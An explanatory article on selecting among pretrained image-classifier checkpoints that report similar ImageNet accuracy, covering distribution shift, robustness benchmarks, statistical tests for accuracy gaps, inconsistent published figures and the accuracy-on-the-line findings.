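# Choosing among pretrained checkpoints that report the same accuracy but differ in robustness

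## What is being chosen, and what it means for a model to hold up

Pretrained checkpoint selection is the task of choosing which set of trained weights to download when a public repository offers several for the same neural network. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The accuracy reported for each set of weights is often not enough to choose by, because two sets can score the same on the standard test and then differ by several points, sometimes by far more, when the pictures change.

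A network's architecture determines which operations it performs on an input, in what order, and how many adjustable numbers, called weights, they use. During training, an optimisation program runs through labelled examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to reduce the error. The training recipe is the set of choices the developer makes about this process, such as which images to use, how long to train, and whether to crop, blur or recolour the images first. Training the same architecture with a different recipe produces different weights, and therefore different behaviour, even though the file is the same size.

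A checkpoint is one saved set of trained weights for a given architecture. A hub is a public repository where anyone can download checkpoints. Two well-known hubs are Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub, which belongs to the machine-learning framework PyTorch. Many checkpoints are available. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares 326 publicly available image classifiers on several qualities besides accuracy.

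### One architecture, three checkpoints

PyTorch's *vit_b_16*, a documentation page for the image library torchvision, lists three checkpoints for the model ViT-B/16, which make a good small example. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that cuts a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and passes them through twelve layers. All three checkpoints sort pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled photographs that is the field's usual benchmark. Two of them start from SWAG, a model that Facebook's research group had already trained on other images.

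| Checkpoint | Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Required preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGENET1K_V1 | From scratch | 81.072% | Resize to 256 pixels (bilinear), crop to 224 |
| IMAGENET1K_SWAG_LINEAR_V1 | SWAG weights left frozen, new linear classifier on top | 81.886% | Resize to 224 pixels (bicubic), crop to 224 |
| IMAGENET1K_SWAG_E2E_V1 | All SWAG weights trained further on ImageNet | 85.304% | Resize to 384 pixels (bicubic), crop to 384 |

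Accuracy here is the share of test pictures for which the network gives its highest score to the right class. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 pictures, so the 0.8-point gap between the top two rows is about 400 pictures. The third checkpoint is well ahead in accuracy, but it needs roughly 55 billion arithmetic operations per picture, while the others need under 18 billion. Its architecture also differs slightly, because the network stores a position vector for each square of the picture. A 384-pixel picture yields 576 squares instead of 196, which adds 291,840 weights.

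The preprocessing column is part of the choice. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* states that there is no standard way to prepare an image, that the right way can vary even between versions of the weights for one model, and that the wrong way may lower accuracy or produce incorrect outputs. PyTorch therefore bundles the correct steps with each checkpoint. A user who swaps in new weights but keeps the old resizing code is not running the model as PyTorch tested it.

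Leaving the choice to the library is no safer, because PyTorch's `DEFAULT` option for ViT-B/16 loads the checkpoint trained from scratch, which has the lowest accuracy of the three. PyTorch's general instructions describe `DEFAULT` as the best available weights, but the example there uses another architecture.

Most people use a simpler method, the accuracy rule, and take the checkpoint with the highest reported accuracy. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) calls test accuracy the most common criterion for choosing among weights of one architecture. Here the rule picks the third checkpoint or, for a user who lacks the compute to run it, narrowly picks the second. The listing has no information about how either would do on a rainy road or with a cheaper camera.

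### Features, probes and fine-tuning

The two SWAG checkpoints illustrate the two standard ways of reusing a network, and understanding the difference requires knowing how a classifier is structured. Nearly all of a classifier's weights are used to turn the picture into a list of numbers, called its feature vector. The last layer turns that list into one score per class. The layer just before it, which outputs the feature vector, is called the penultimate layer.

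In ViT-B/16 the feature vector has 768 numbers, as one can read off PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer*. For each class c the last layer computes

s_c = w_c · z + b_c

where z is the feature vector, w_c is a list of 768 weights belonging to that class, and b_c is a single offset. The class with the highest s_c is the prediction. With 1,000 classes this comes to 769,000 weights, less than 1% of the network. One can think of each picture as a point in a space of 768 dimensions, in which the last layer can only draw flat boundaries. If the earlier layers put cats and dogs in a tangle, no choice of last layer will separate them cleanly.

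A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a checkpoint's frozen features, so the developer fits only a new last layer. Fine-tuning also continues training the earlier layers, usually all of them. PyTorch's second checkpoint is a linear probe on SWAG, and its third is a fine-tuned SWAG model. The third scores 3.4 points higher, but it also takes larger images, so we can't determine from the listing how much of the gain comes from fine-tuning.

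### In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

All the figures in the table are in-distribution (ID) accuracies, measured on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The SWAG checkpoints fit this definition somewhat loosely, since most of their training used other images, but ImageNet supplied the last stage. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data that differ systematically from the training data.

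*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines distribution shift in terms of probability. Training examples, each a pair of an input X and a label Y, come from a distribution P_tr(X, Y), and test examples come from P_te(X, Y). When the two distributions are equal, accuracy on ordinary held-out data is a fair estimate of accuracy on the test examples. When P_tr ≠ P_te, a distribution shift has occurred, and the estimate may be badly wrong. A checkpoint thus has one ID accuracy but a separate OOD accuracy for each way the data can differ. The survey adds that no model can handle data that bear no resemblance to its training data, and that a single model can hardly handle all reasonable shifts at once.

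Two checkpoints with equal ID accuracy can still behave differently on other data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance, much as a system of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of clinical risk from health records, they found that such models diverged on tests of their behaviour outside the training data. Changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, could be enough to cause this. The held-out test cannot separate these models, so which one a developer publishes is largely a matter of chance.

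### What "robust" can mean

Robustness most often means accuracy under same-label shift, where the inputs change but the classes stay the same. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network that trained on clear, sunny-day images and then struggles in the rain. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural from synthetic shifts within this category. A natural shift uses unmodified pictures collected in a different way, such as photographs of the same kinds of object in a wider variety of scenes. A synthetic shift comes from editing existing pictures by adding noise, blur, simulated fog or heavy JPEG compression.

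Researchers run many synthetic tests because they are easy to run and exactly repeatable. But across 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shift often carried over little or not at all to natural shift, so a good score on artificial blur is weak evidence about how a model will handle a new camera. The strength of the shift also matters. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that increases shifts gradually, failures accumulated steadily as snow got heavier but clustered around one strength when the pictures took on a cartoon style.

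A model can also rely on a misleading cue. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied strongly on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn markings around the lesions they judged cancerous. A mole that a patient photographs at home has no ink on it. Average accuracy on the clinic's pictures can be excellent while accuracy on unmarked cancers is poor, so a useful test measures accuracy on each subgroup, especially the worst one. This problem is worse than underspecification because the markings carried real information about the diagnosis, possibly more than the picture did. The model with the best possible ID accuracy has to use them, so choosing by accuracy can favor the wrong checkpoint.

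Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that somebody has altered on purpose. For example, someone might try to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter by changing its pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested for this in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* with projected gradient descent, an attack that uses the network's error gradient to determine which way to change each pixel. They allowed 40 steps and kept every pixel within half a brightness level, on a scale of 255, of its original value. They chose such a small limit because ordinary models break so easily.

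The usual defence against adversarial attacks is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on images altered to fool it. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) cites earlier findings that this can lower both standard accuracy and robustness to distribution shift. A checkpoint with "robust" in its name may therefore be a poor choice for someone who mainly needs a model that handles changes in weather.

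New-class transfer drops the original classes altogether. ImageNet has no classes for weaving faults, but a textile mill that wants to sort them can keep a checkpoint's features, throw away the last layer and train a linear probe on its own photographs of faults. Chou and colleagues consider this substantially harder than a shift that preserves the labels. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and then measured how well linear probes on the features performed on other datasets, such as CIFAR-100, with no classes in common. The old class scores are useless in such a test, so the result depends on how the features arrange pictures of things the network never trained on.

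### Winning one test and losing another

A checkpoint can come first on one robustness test and last on another. Gavrikov and Keuper measured 48 checkpoints of ResNet-50, an older and very popular architecture, using the same code and system for all of them. None was trained on extra data. Ten of the 48 have ImageNet accuracies between 75.3% and 76.2%. Among these ten, a checkpoint called SwAV, which learned its features without labels, ranks first on ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally hard photographs. It ranks last on Stylized ImageNet, where artistic filters have destroyed the texture of the pictures, with an accuracy of 30.4% against 64.5% for the best of the ten. The last place is harder to dismiss than the first, because SwAV classified only 5.5% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly.

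The clearest example is a pair of checkpoints, A1 and A1H, from timm, an open-source library of image models. Both score 80.10% on ImageNet in Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other.

| Test | A1 | A1H |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.10% | 80.10% |
| Artificial corruptions (ImageNet-C) | 50.93% | 49.36% |
| Naturally hard photographs (ImageNet-A) | 11.03% | 15.21% |
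| Adversarial attack | 27.74% | 36.11% |

The natural measure of a wrong choice is the gap to oracle, the OOD accuracy lost by taking the selected checkpoint instead of the best candidate. If these two are the only candidates, picking A1H loses 1.6 points when the deployment pictures look like the corrupted ones. Picking A1 loses 4.2 points when they look like the hard photographs, and 8.4 points under attack. On these numbers, A1H is the better choice for anyone who doesn't know what conditions to expect, but A1 is better for someone who expects noise and blur.

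Across all 48 checkpoints, scores on most of the benchmarks rise and fall together, with Stylized ImageNet and the adversarial attack as the main exceptions. Reversals matter most when checkpoints are nearly equal, as they tend to be when a person is choosing between two similar entries on a hub.

### What the chooser has to work with

How well someone can choose a checkpoint depends on what they can measure. Yu and colleagues sort evaluation methods by whether the test data is labelled, unlabelled or unavailable. Among people who download a checkpoint and have no test data, some have the data it was trained on and others don't, so there are four situations in all.

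Users with the least information have only the hub page, which gives the reported accuracy, the preprocessing and usually a link to the training recipe. They can also look for published results on the same checkpoint. A ResNet-50 user, for example, can learn a good deal from Gavrikov and Keuper's results without running anything.

A chooser who also has the original data can run every candidate on it, both to remeasure ID accuracy under identical conditions and to compute source-only scores. These scores use only a checkpoint and its original data, with no data from deployment. One example is a measure of how each class's feature vectors spread out. Using such scores means inferring behaviour on unseen data from properties of the model, which Yu and colleagues regard as generally the harder approach.

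Unlabelled deployment data are often easy to get. A hospital with a new scanner may have thousands of scans within weeks, long before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses. One can't compute accuracy without labels, but one can measure each candidate's confidence, how often the candidates' predictions agree, and how far the new feature vectors lie from the old ones. Each of these measurements may help predict OOD accuracy.

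With labelled deployment data, the chooser can measure OOD accuracy directly, but needs enough labels to do it reliably. Labels cost money, and a comparison based on a few dozen can easily put two close candidates in the wrong order. A sample from this month may also not resemble next year's data. Anyone who wants new-class transfer will eventually need labelled data, because training a linear probe requires labels for the new classes.

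## Checking whether the reported accuracies are really equal

### How people choose now

Many people don't start from accuracy. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 Hugging Face users, of whom 11 worked with language models and six with vision models. The interviewees usually chose an architecture first and then a checkpoint of it. Most chose the checkpoint by popularity, because they took it as a sign that other people trusted the model. They also tended to prefer releases from large technology companies. Some then downloaded a few candidates, fine-tuned them and compared the results.

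Nine of the 12 participants said that a model's actual performance often differed from what its developers claimed, and ten complained of missing details, which ranged from the training data to robustness. Two couldn't reproduce published results even after following the published steps on the same hardware. The sample was small and drawn from the hub's most prolific contributors, so ordinary users may well check less than these participants did.

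The search tools on model hubs don't help much. *PTMPicker* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical search on Hugging Face, in which the user picks one of 44 task tags, such as image classification, and sorts the results by trending status, downloads, likes or recency. The user then has to read the model cards, which are the models' documentation pages, one at a time. Of the 543,949 models that Liu and colleagues collected, starting in early 2024, only 253,561 had a non-empty card. Renggli, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *SHiFT*, found the same plain search fields and filters on TensorFlow Hub and PyTorch Hub. In their experience, many users took the latest model.

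Popular models tend to be better documented, but that doesn't show that their weights are better. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,909 Hugging Face models and compared the top tenth by downloads with the bottom 80%. The popular models had a median card length of 451 words, against 234 for the others, and more code examples and links to papers. The two groups barely differed in whether their metadata reported any performance results. Wu and colleagues did not measure how good the models were, so their data can't show whether a popular checkpoint beats one that hardly anybody downloads. They also excluded repositories smaller than 300 mebibytes. A single copy of ResNet-50 takes about 100 megabytes, so the sample probably lacks many ordinary image classifiers.

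To make reported scores easier to find and check, Hugging Face launched a system in February 2026 that collects scores from model repositories and displays them on a leaderboard for each benchmark, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). The system's documentation, Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, still describes it as a work in progress. Anyone can submit a score for any model. They must give the benchmark, task and value, but notes on how they ran the test are optional. A "verified" badge means that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own job service with a standard tool, while a "community" badge marks a proposed score that the model's owner has not yet merged.

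The verified badge is worth looking for because it is the only one of these badges that certifies how the evaluation was run. But the documentation's example benchmarks, such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, all test language models, so someone comparing image classifiers will probably still depend on figures that the developers measured themselves.

### How large a gap has to be

Even a carefully measured accuracy depends on which pictures happened to be in the test. Suppose a checkpoint is right on a share p of all pictures of a certain kind, and the test uses n of them, drawn at random. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and p, is

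SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy of 80% measured on 50,000 pictures, the standard error is 0.18 percentage points, or about 89 pictures. About 95% of tests of this size would give a figure within 0.35 points of the true value. PyTorch prints its accuracies to three decimal places, enough to show a difference of one picture.

When two checkpoints are tested on the same pictures, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the pictures that exactly one of them gets right. Both get the easy pictures right and the very hard ones wrong, so those pictures don't affect the difference. Combining the two standard errors as if the tests were separate ignores this overlap and is usually too strict. It gives the difference a standard error of 0.25 points, so a gap would have to reach about 0.5 points to stand out.

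Let b be the number of pictures that only checkpoint A classifies correctly, and c the number that only checkpoint B does. The difference in accuracy is (b − c) / n, and when the gap is small its standard error is very nearly

SE of the difference = √(b + c) / n

If the two checkpoints differ in correctness on 10% of 50,000 pictures, then b + c = 5,000 and the standard error is 0.14 points. The usual margin is twice that, so gaps under about 0.3 points are ties. For a tie, the test result doesn't establish which checkpoint is better, or that they are equal. Even if both score exactly 80%, each gets 2,500 pictures right that the other gets wrong.

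McNemar's test turns this into a formal comparison. If A and B are equally accurate, each picture on which they differ is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. One therefore computes

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and treats the gap as real if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. With only a couple of dozen such pictures the approximation gets poor, and it is better to compute the coin-toss probability exactly.

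PyTorch's two checkpoints for MobileNet V2, a small network for phones, show why the test needs more than the published figures. Their accuracies are 71.878% and 72.154%, the closest pair for one architecture in PyTorch's main table. The gap is 138 pictures. Whether it means anything depends on how often the two disagree:

| Pictures on which exactly one is right | z | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (5%) | 2.76 | The second checkpoint is better |
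| 5,000 (10%) | 1.95 | Borderline |
| 7,500 (15%) | 1.59 | Tie |

The published accuracies give b − c but not b + c, so finding b + c requires running both checkpoints. Larger gaps don't require this. The gap of 407 images between the from-scratch and frozen-SWAG checkpoints of ViT-B/16 would be statistically significant even if their errors were independent, so the SWAG checkpoint is better on ImageNet, at least with the preprocessing that comes with it.

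Comparing many candidates makes false alarms more likely. Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two of those pairs would pass the 1.96 threshold on average. Raising the threshold to about 3.3 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. At 10% disagreement, a gap then has to be nearly half a percentage point to pass.

### When two figures measure different things

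The figures often come from different tests, but all of this assumes they come from the same one. Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues (2022), in *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks*, compared the accuracies that four collections (Torchvision, Keras Applications, TensorFlow Model Garden and ONNX Model Zoo) reported for models of the same name. For 12 of the 35 architectures, the highest and lowest figures differed by more than 0.96 points, and the largest difference was 2.62 points. Keras reported 76.6% for its 152-layer ResNet, which was lower than Torchvision's figures for both its 152-layer version (78.31%) and its 101-layer version (77.37%).

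Sticking to one collection would not have solved the problem, because Torchvision had the highest figure for 48% of the models it offered and the lowest for 41%. Montes and colleagues used the published figures without rerunning the models, so their study can't show whether a higher figure came from better weights or a more favourable way of measuring. It also doesn't show that anyone misreported a result. The evidence here for gaps between claimed and actual performance comes from Jiang and colleagues' interviewees, whose accounts don't show how large those gaps typically are.

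Some models with the same name were different networks. ONNX offered SqueezeNet 1.1 under the name SqueezeNet 1.0, and Torchvision's version of 1.0 needed 2.31 times as many operations. The 50-layer ResNet V2 in Keras had shortcut connections that the original paper did not describe. Keras reported 76% accuracy for that model, and ONNX reported 75.81% for its counterpart. The gap of 0.19 points is 95 pictures, which would be a tie at 10% disagreement, and Keras's figure looks rounded, so the comparison doesn't support Montes and colleagues' claim that the Keras model is more accurate. It does support the claim that the Keras model needs less computation, with 3.49 billion operations per picture instead of 4.12 billion.

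Chance in training may explain part of the larger gaps. Montes and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy varied by up to 10.8% between training runs that differed only in their random elements. This variation matters a lot to someone judging a training recipe, but someone who downloads a finished checkpoint can ignore it because the weights no longer change.

Preprocessing can change a model's reported accuracy even when the weights stay the same. The ResNet V2 models in TensorFlow Model Garden take images of 299 by 299 pixels, while the original paper used 224 by 224. The larger images have 78% more pixels, and the extra detail may raise accuracy.

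Cropping also matters, even when the final image size is the same. The preprocessing for PyTorch's from-scratch ViT-B/16 discards 23% of the area of a square photograph, while the preprocessing for the frozen-SWAG checkpoint keeps the whole square. Running the SWAG checkpoint with the from-scratch checkpoint's preprocessing makes objects about 14% larger than intended and cuts off the edges of the scene.

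These two recipes also use different interpolation, the calculation that fills in pixel values when a picture changes size. Bilinear interpolation roughly averages the four nearest pixels, while bicubic uses sixteen and keeps edges sharper. Software libraries can implement the same method slightly differently. The effect on accuracy depends on the checkpoint, and the only reliable way to measure it is to run the checkpoint with both methods.

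Scoring can also differ. PyTorch's figures come from a single crop per picture, but some developers average the predictions over several crops, which usually raises accuracy. Researchers have also published corrected labels for ImageNet because some of the originals are wrong, and scores on the two sets of labels are not comparable. The problem extends beyond images. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for AI test results, notes that scores differ between evaluation frameworks.

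### Checkpoints selected on the test data

A training run usually produces many snapshots, and the developer must choose one to publish. The proper method is to compare them on validation data held out from training and to use the test data only once, at the end. If the developer instead publishes the snapshot with the best test score, that score is partly luck and tends to overstate the snapshot's accuracy.

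With ImageNet, it is hard to rule out that developers chose a snapshot using the same pictures on which they report its accuracy. The organisers kept the official test labels private, so researchers normally report accuracy on the validation pictures, which developers can also use to monitor training. Suppose a developer has ten equally good snapshots, and any two differ in correctness on 10% of the pictures. By a rough calculation, the highest-scoring one will score about 0.15 points too high on average. This is half of the 0.3-point margin for a tie, so it could easily decide a close comparison between a checkpoint selected this way and one that was not.

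The effect can be much larger when the test data differ from the training data. In *What Does LOL Measure?*, Srinivasan (2026) studied programs that brighten dark photographs, using two standard benchmarks, LOL-v1 and LOLv2-Real. Results on these benchmarks are usually scored by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures in decibels (dB) how close the output is to a properly lit reference photograph. Each extra decibel means the squared error is about 21% lower. Srinivasan trained a small network from scratch five times, held out 50 training pairs for validation, and scored a snapshot every 1,000 steps on both the validation and the test pictures. The last column below shows how much higher the test score is when the snapshot is chosen by its test score instead of its validation score.

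| Benchmark | Step chosen on validation data | Step chosen on test data | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOL-v1, first run | 9,000 | 6,000 | 0.12 dB |
| LOL-v1, second run | 10,000 | 14,000 | 0.08 dB |
| LOL-v1, third run | 11,000 | 8,000 | 0.16 dB |
| LOLv2-Real, first run | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.92 dB |
| LOLv2-Real, second run | 11,000 | 2,000 | 2.03 dB |

In both LOLv2-Real runs, the snapshot that scored best on the test data was badly undertrained, with a validation score about 3 dB below the best. It did well because the reference photographs in the test set are 14% darker than those in the training set, and the network still produced dark pictures early in training. A small test set can't be the main explanation for the larger inflation on LOLv2-Real, which has 100 test pictures, while LOL-v1 has only 15.

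Srinivasan cautions that five runs of one architecture demonstrate a mechanism but do not estimate how common or severe it is elsewhere. However, the public training settings of three well-known methods in this field, HVI-CIDNet, Retinexformer and IAT, use the test pictures for validation, so their developers also selected the released checkpoints on test data. HVI-CIDNet's evaluation script for LOLv2-Real also multiplies the brightness of the output by about 0.8. Without that step, its score falls from 23.89 to 20.56 dB and IAT ranks first. Srinivasan does not know how HVI-CIDNet's developers chose this setting.

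For ImageNet, the inflation is probably closer to the small calculated figure than to the LOLv2-Real result, because its validation and training pictures came from the same collection effort. Srinivasan also cites earlier work in which large classification benchmarks remained fairly reliable under repeated use. The decibel figures can't be converted directly into points of accuracy, but they are a reason to ask how a developer selected a checkpoint, especially when the benchmark is small or its test set has an unusual origin.

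### Rerunning the candidates

The remedy for most of these problems is to run every candidate on one labelled set. That removes differences in scoring and provides the counts that McNemar's test needs. It takes a few steps:

1. Choose the pictures. New ones from the same source as the training data are best, because no developer can have used them for selection. The ImageNet validation set is the practical fallback, but a rerun on it will reproduce any inflation from selection along with the rest of the score.
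2. Load each checkpoint by its exact name and write the name down. PyTorch warns that its `DEFAULT` weights may change between versions.
3. Apply each checkpoint's own documented preprocessing. Forcing all candidates through the same resizing and cropping looks fairer, but it handicaps those trained for something else. An exception is when the deployment system has a fixed limit, such as a camera or processor that can only handle 224-pixel pictures. Then the test should have that limit too.
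4. Switch the network to evaluation mode with `model.eval()`, since some layers work differently during training, and check that the class numbers match the labels. PyTorch stores the list of class names with each set of weights.
5. Run each checkpoint on its original benchmark, if possible, and compare the result with the published figure. The standard error is no excuse for a mismatch here. The same weights, pictures and preprocessing should give almost exactly the same accuracy, so a half-point shortfall points to a mistake in the setup or in the published figure. Srinivasan made this check on 11 released checkpoints and came within 0.09 dB of every published score.
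6. Save the results for every picture, including its identifier, the true class and all the class scores. For 50,000 pictures and 1,000 classes, the scores take about 200 megabytes per checkpoint.

With these files, b and c are simple counts for any pair of candidates. The chooser can drop a checkpoint that is clearly less accurate on the original kind of data, unless there is reason to expect it to perform better on the new kind, and treat those within the margin as tied. The chooser can also use the saved scores later to compare the candidates on one class or one group of pictures without rerunning them.

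## When the highest reported accuracy is a good guide, and when it is not

Evaluating all the candidates on the same images shows which have a real lead in in-distribution (ID) accuracy and which are tied. A lead of several points carries over to many kinds of new data, so choosing by accuracy is a reasonable way to discard weak checkpoints. It helps little when candidates are close, and under some conditions it leads to the worse choice.

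### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence for the accuracy rule comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied more than 3,000 trained models. They trained many models on one dataset, tested each on held-out data from that dataset and on a shifted dataset, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training pictures, to large neural networks. On many shifts, nearly all the points lay along one line, so a model's ID accuracy closely predicted its OOD accuracy, even where the OOD accuracy was much lower.

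The line is straight only on a stretched scale. Miller and colleagues used the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84, 90% into 1.28 and 99% into 2.33, so a point of accuracy counts for more near the ceiling. The fitted line is

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset

and each shift has its own slope and offset. With a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.4, for example, a model with 80% ID accuracy should score about 67% on the new data, and a model with 90% should score about 81%.

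The table shows some of the results. R² is the share of the variation in probit-transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Original data | What changes | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New test set, collected in nearly the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New test set, collected in nearly the same way (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
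| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam), models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Training for longer, adding more data of the same kind or changing the size of the model generally moved it along the line, without lifting it above. Miller and colleagues conclude that if the expected shifts follow such a line, choosing the best model for them reduces to choosing the best model on the ID test. They stress the "if". (Researchers later found a similar line for how often two models agree, which one can measure without labels.)

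They also offer a simple theory of why one line can fit such different classifiers. Suppose the pictures of two classes scatter around the points μ and −μ in a space of d dimensions, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weight vector θ has length 1 is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a displacement of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. The new accuracy is then

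Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The product θ·Δ is therefore small, typically around 1/√d, and the last term nearly vanishes. As a result, every classifier lies close to the same line, with slope α/γ.

This argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. An attacker who tailors the change to the network breaks that condition. Pretraining data that happened to include similar changes may also break it, and the checkpoint can then end up above the line.

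### Shifts that break the line

Accuracy was a very poor guide on Camelyon17, one of the exceptions that Miller and colleagues report. The task is to decide whether a patch of tissue contains any tumour, and the OOD images come from a hospital that supplied no training images and that stains and scans its samples differently. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, and starting from ImageNet weights did not make ID accuracy more predictive of OOD accuracy. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread significantly but did not remove it.

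Some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 also weaken the linear relationship between accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures. With ordinary Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel independently, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues used noise with the same pattern of variation as the pictures, in which neighbouring pixels tend to change together. This is probably because real pictures have little of the fine, grainy variation found in ordinary noise, so a test on clean pictures barely measures a model's sensitivity to it.

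In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) found the same divide among CIFAR-10 networks with 50% to 95% of their weights pruned. For one standard kind of pruning, the average R² between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.96 for changes in brightness and 0.85 for changes in contrast, but only 0.51 for blur, 0.44 for pixelation and 0.16 for Gaussian noise. ID accuracy is therefore a less reliable guide to performance with a grainy sensor than in darker rooms, at least with small images like these. Miller and colleagues found that, for every corruption, ID and OOD accuracy followed a line more closely on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

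### A wider survey of shifts

A few well-known benchmarks can't show how common the line is. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, therefore collected 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets from ten tasks, including sketches, car interiors and wildlife cameras. They took nine architectures with ImageNet weights, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, and plotted ID against OOD accuracy for each pair. Four patterns appeared:

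- On some pairs, OOD accuracy rose steadily with ID accuracy, as when networks trained on clip art classified sketches.
- On others the points formed a vertical line, so networks with nearly the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, had very different OOD accuracies. Networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs behaved this way.
- Sometimes all the networks did badly on the new data, whatever their ID accuracy.
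- Sometimes the points formed a shapeless cloud, as between two wildlife cameras at different locations.

Wenzel and colleagues report that out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy did not typically rise steadily with in-distribution (ID) accuracy. However, they never saw a pair of datasets on which higher ID accuracy systematically went with lower OOD accuracy, and they still recommend maximising ID accuracy. Their evidence suggests that choosing the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy often fails to improve OOD accuracy but seldom reduces it.

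Wenzel and colleagues found that the order of the networks looked largely random from one dataset pair to another. They argue that if the vertical lines appeared only because the ID test was too easy to separate good networks from bad, the same networks should have come out on top on every dataset.

They also compared ID accuracy with other measures computable from the original data, including accuracy on artificially corrupted pictures, accuracy under adversarial attack, and calibration error, the mismatch between a network's confidence and how often it is right. ID accuracy had the strongest rank correlation with OOD accuracy, and after adjusting for it, they found that the other measures added only a little. The correlation between calibration and OOD accuracy was strongly positive on one wildlife task but strongly negative on satellite images.

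The best predictor of accuracy on a shifted dataset was accuracy on a different shifted dataset for the same task, which added substantial information to in-distribution accuracy. For example, a checkpoint's accuracy on labelled images from one new hospital can help predict its accuracy at another.

These results are averages over many tasks, and the candidates ranged from networks that had seen ten examples per class to networks trained on full datasets. Candidates that differ this much are easier to rank by ID accuracy. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked at individual shifts and concluded that no single measure, including ID accuracy, was consistently the best explanation of OOD accuracy.

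### Effective robustness, and why the line can't break a tie

Effective robustness is a checkpoint's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that one would expect from its ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues define it as

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

where f is the checkpoint and β is a curve fitted to ordinary models, those trained without any special effort at robustness. A checkpoint on the curve has an effective robustness of zero. In statistical terms, ρ is the residual of the fit.

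Of two checkpoints from their paper, checkpoint A scores 80% on the original data and 75% on the new data, and checkpoint B scores 90% and 76%. If β is the illustrative line above, it predicts 67% on the new data for A and 81% for B, so A has an effective robustness of about +8 points and B of about −5. B is still the better choice for the new data, by one point, because its higher original accuracy makes up for its larger drop. Effective robustness is useful for judging a training recipe, but someone choosing a checkpoint needs OOD accuracy.

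Adversarially trained models can have positive effective robustness even when robustness training lowers their accuracy on the same test. Taori and colleagues tested models on video clips and counted the worst prediction among neighbouring frames. On one of these tests, the adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but among ResNet-50 models, robustness training lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5 points.

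When ID accuracies are equal, the distinction disappears. If A and B both score x on the original data, the curve predicts β(x) for both, and

acc_OOD(A) − acc_OOD(B) = ρ(A) − ρ(B)

When two checkpoints report the same accuracy, the line fitted between reported accuracy and accuracy on new data predicts the same result for both, so it can't show which is better. Any difference between them on the new data is a difference in effective robustness, which is how far a checkpoint's accuracy falls above or below the line. For example, the A1 and A1H checkpoints of ResNet-50 both score 80.10% on ImageNet but differ by 4.2 points on naturally hard photographs.

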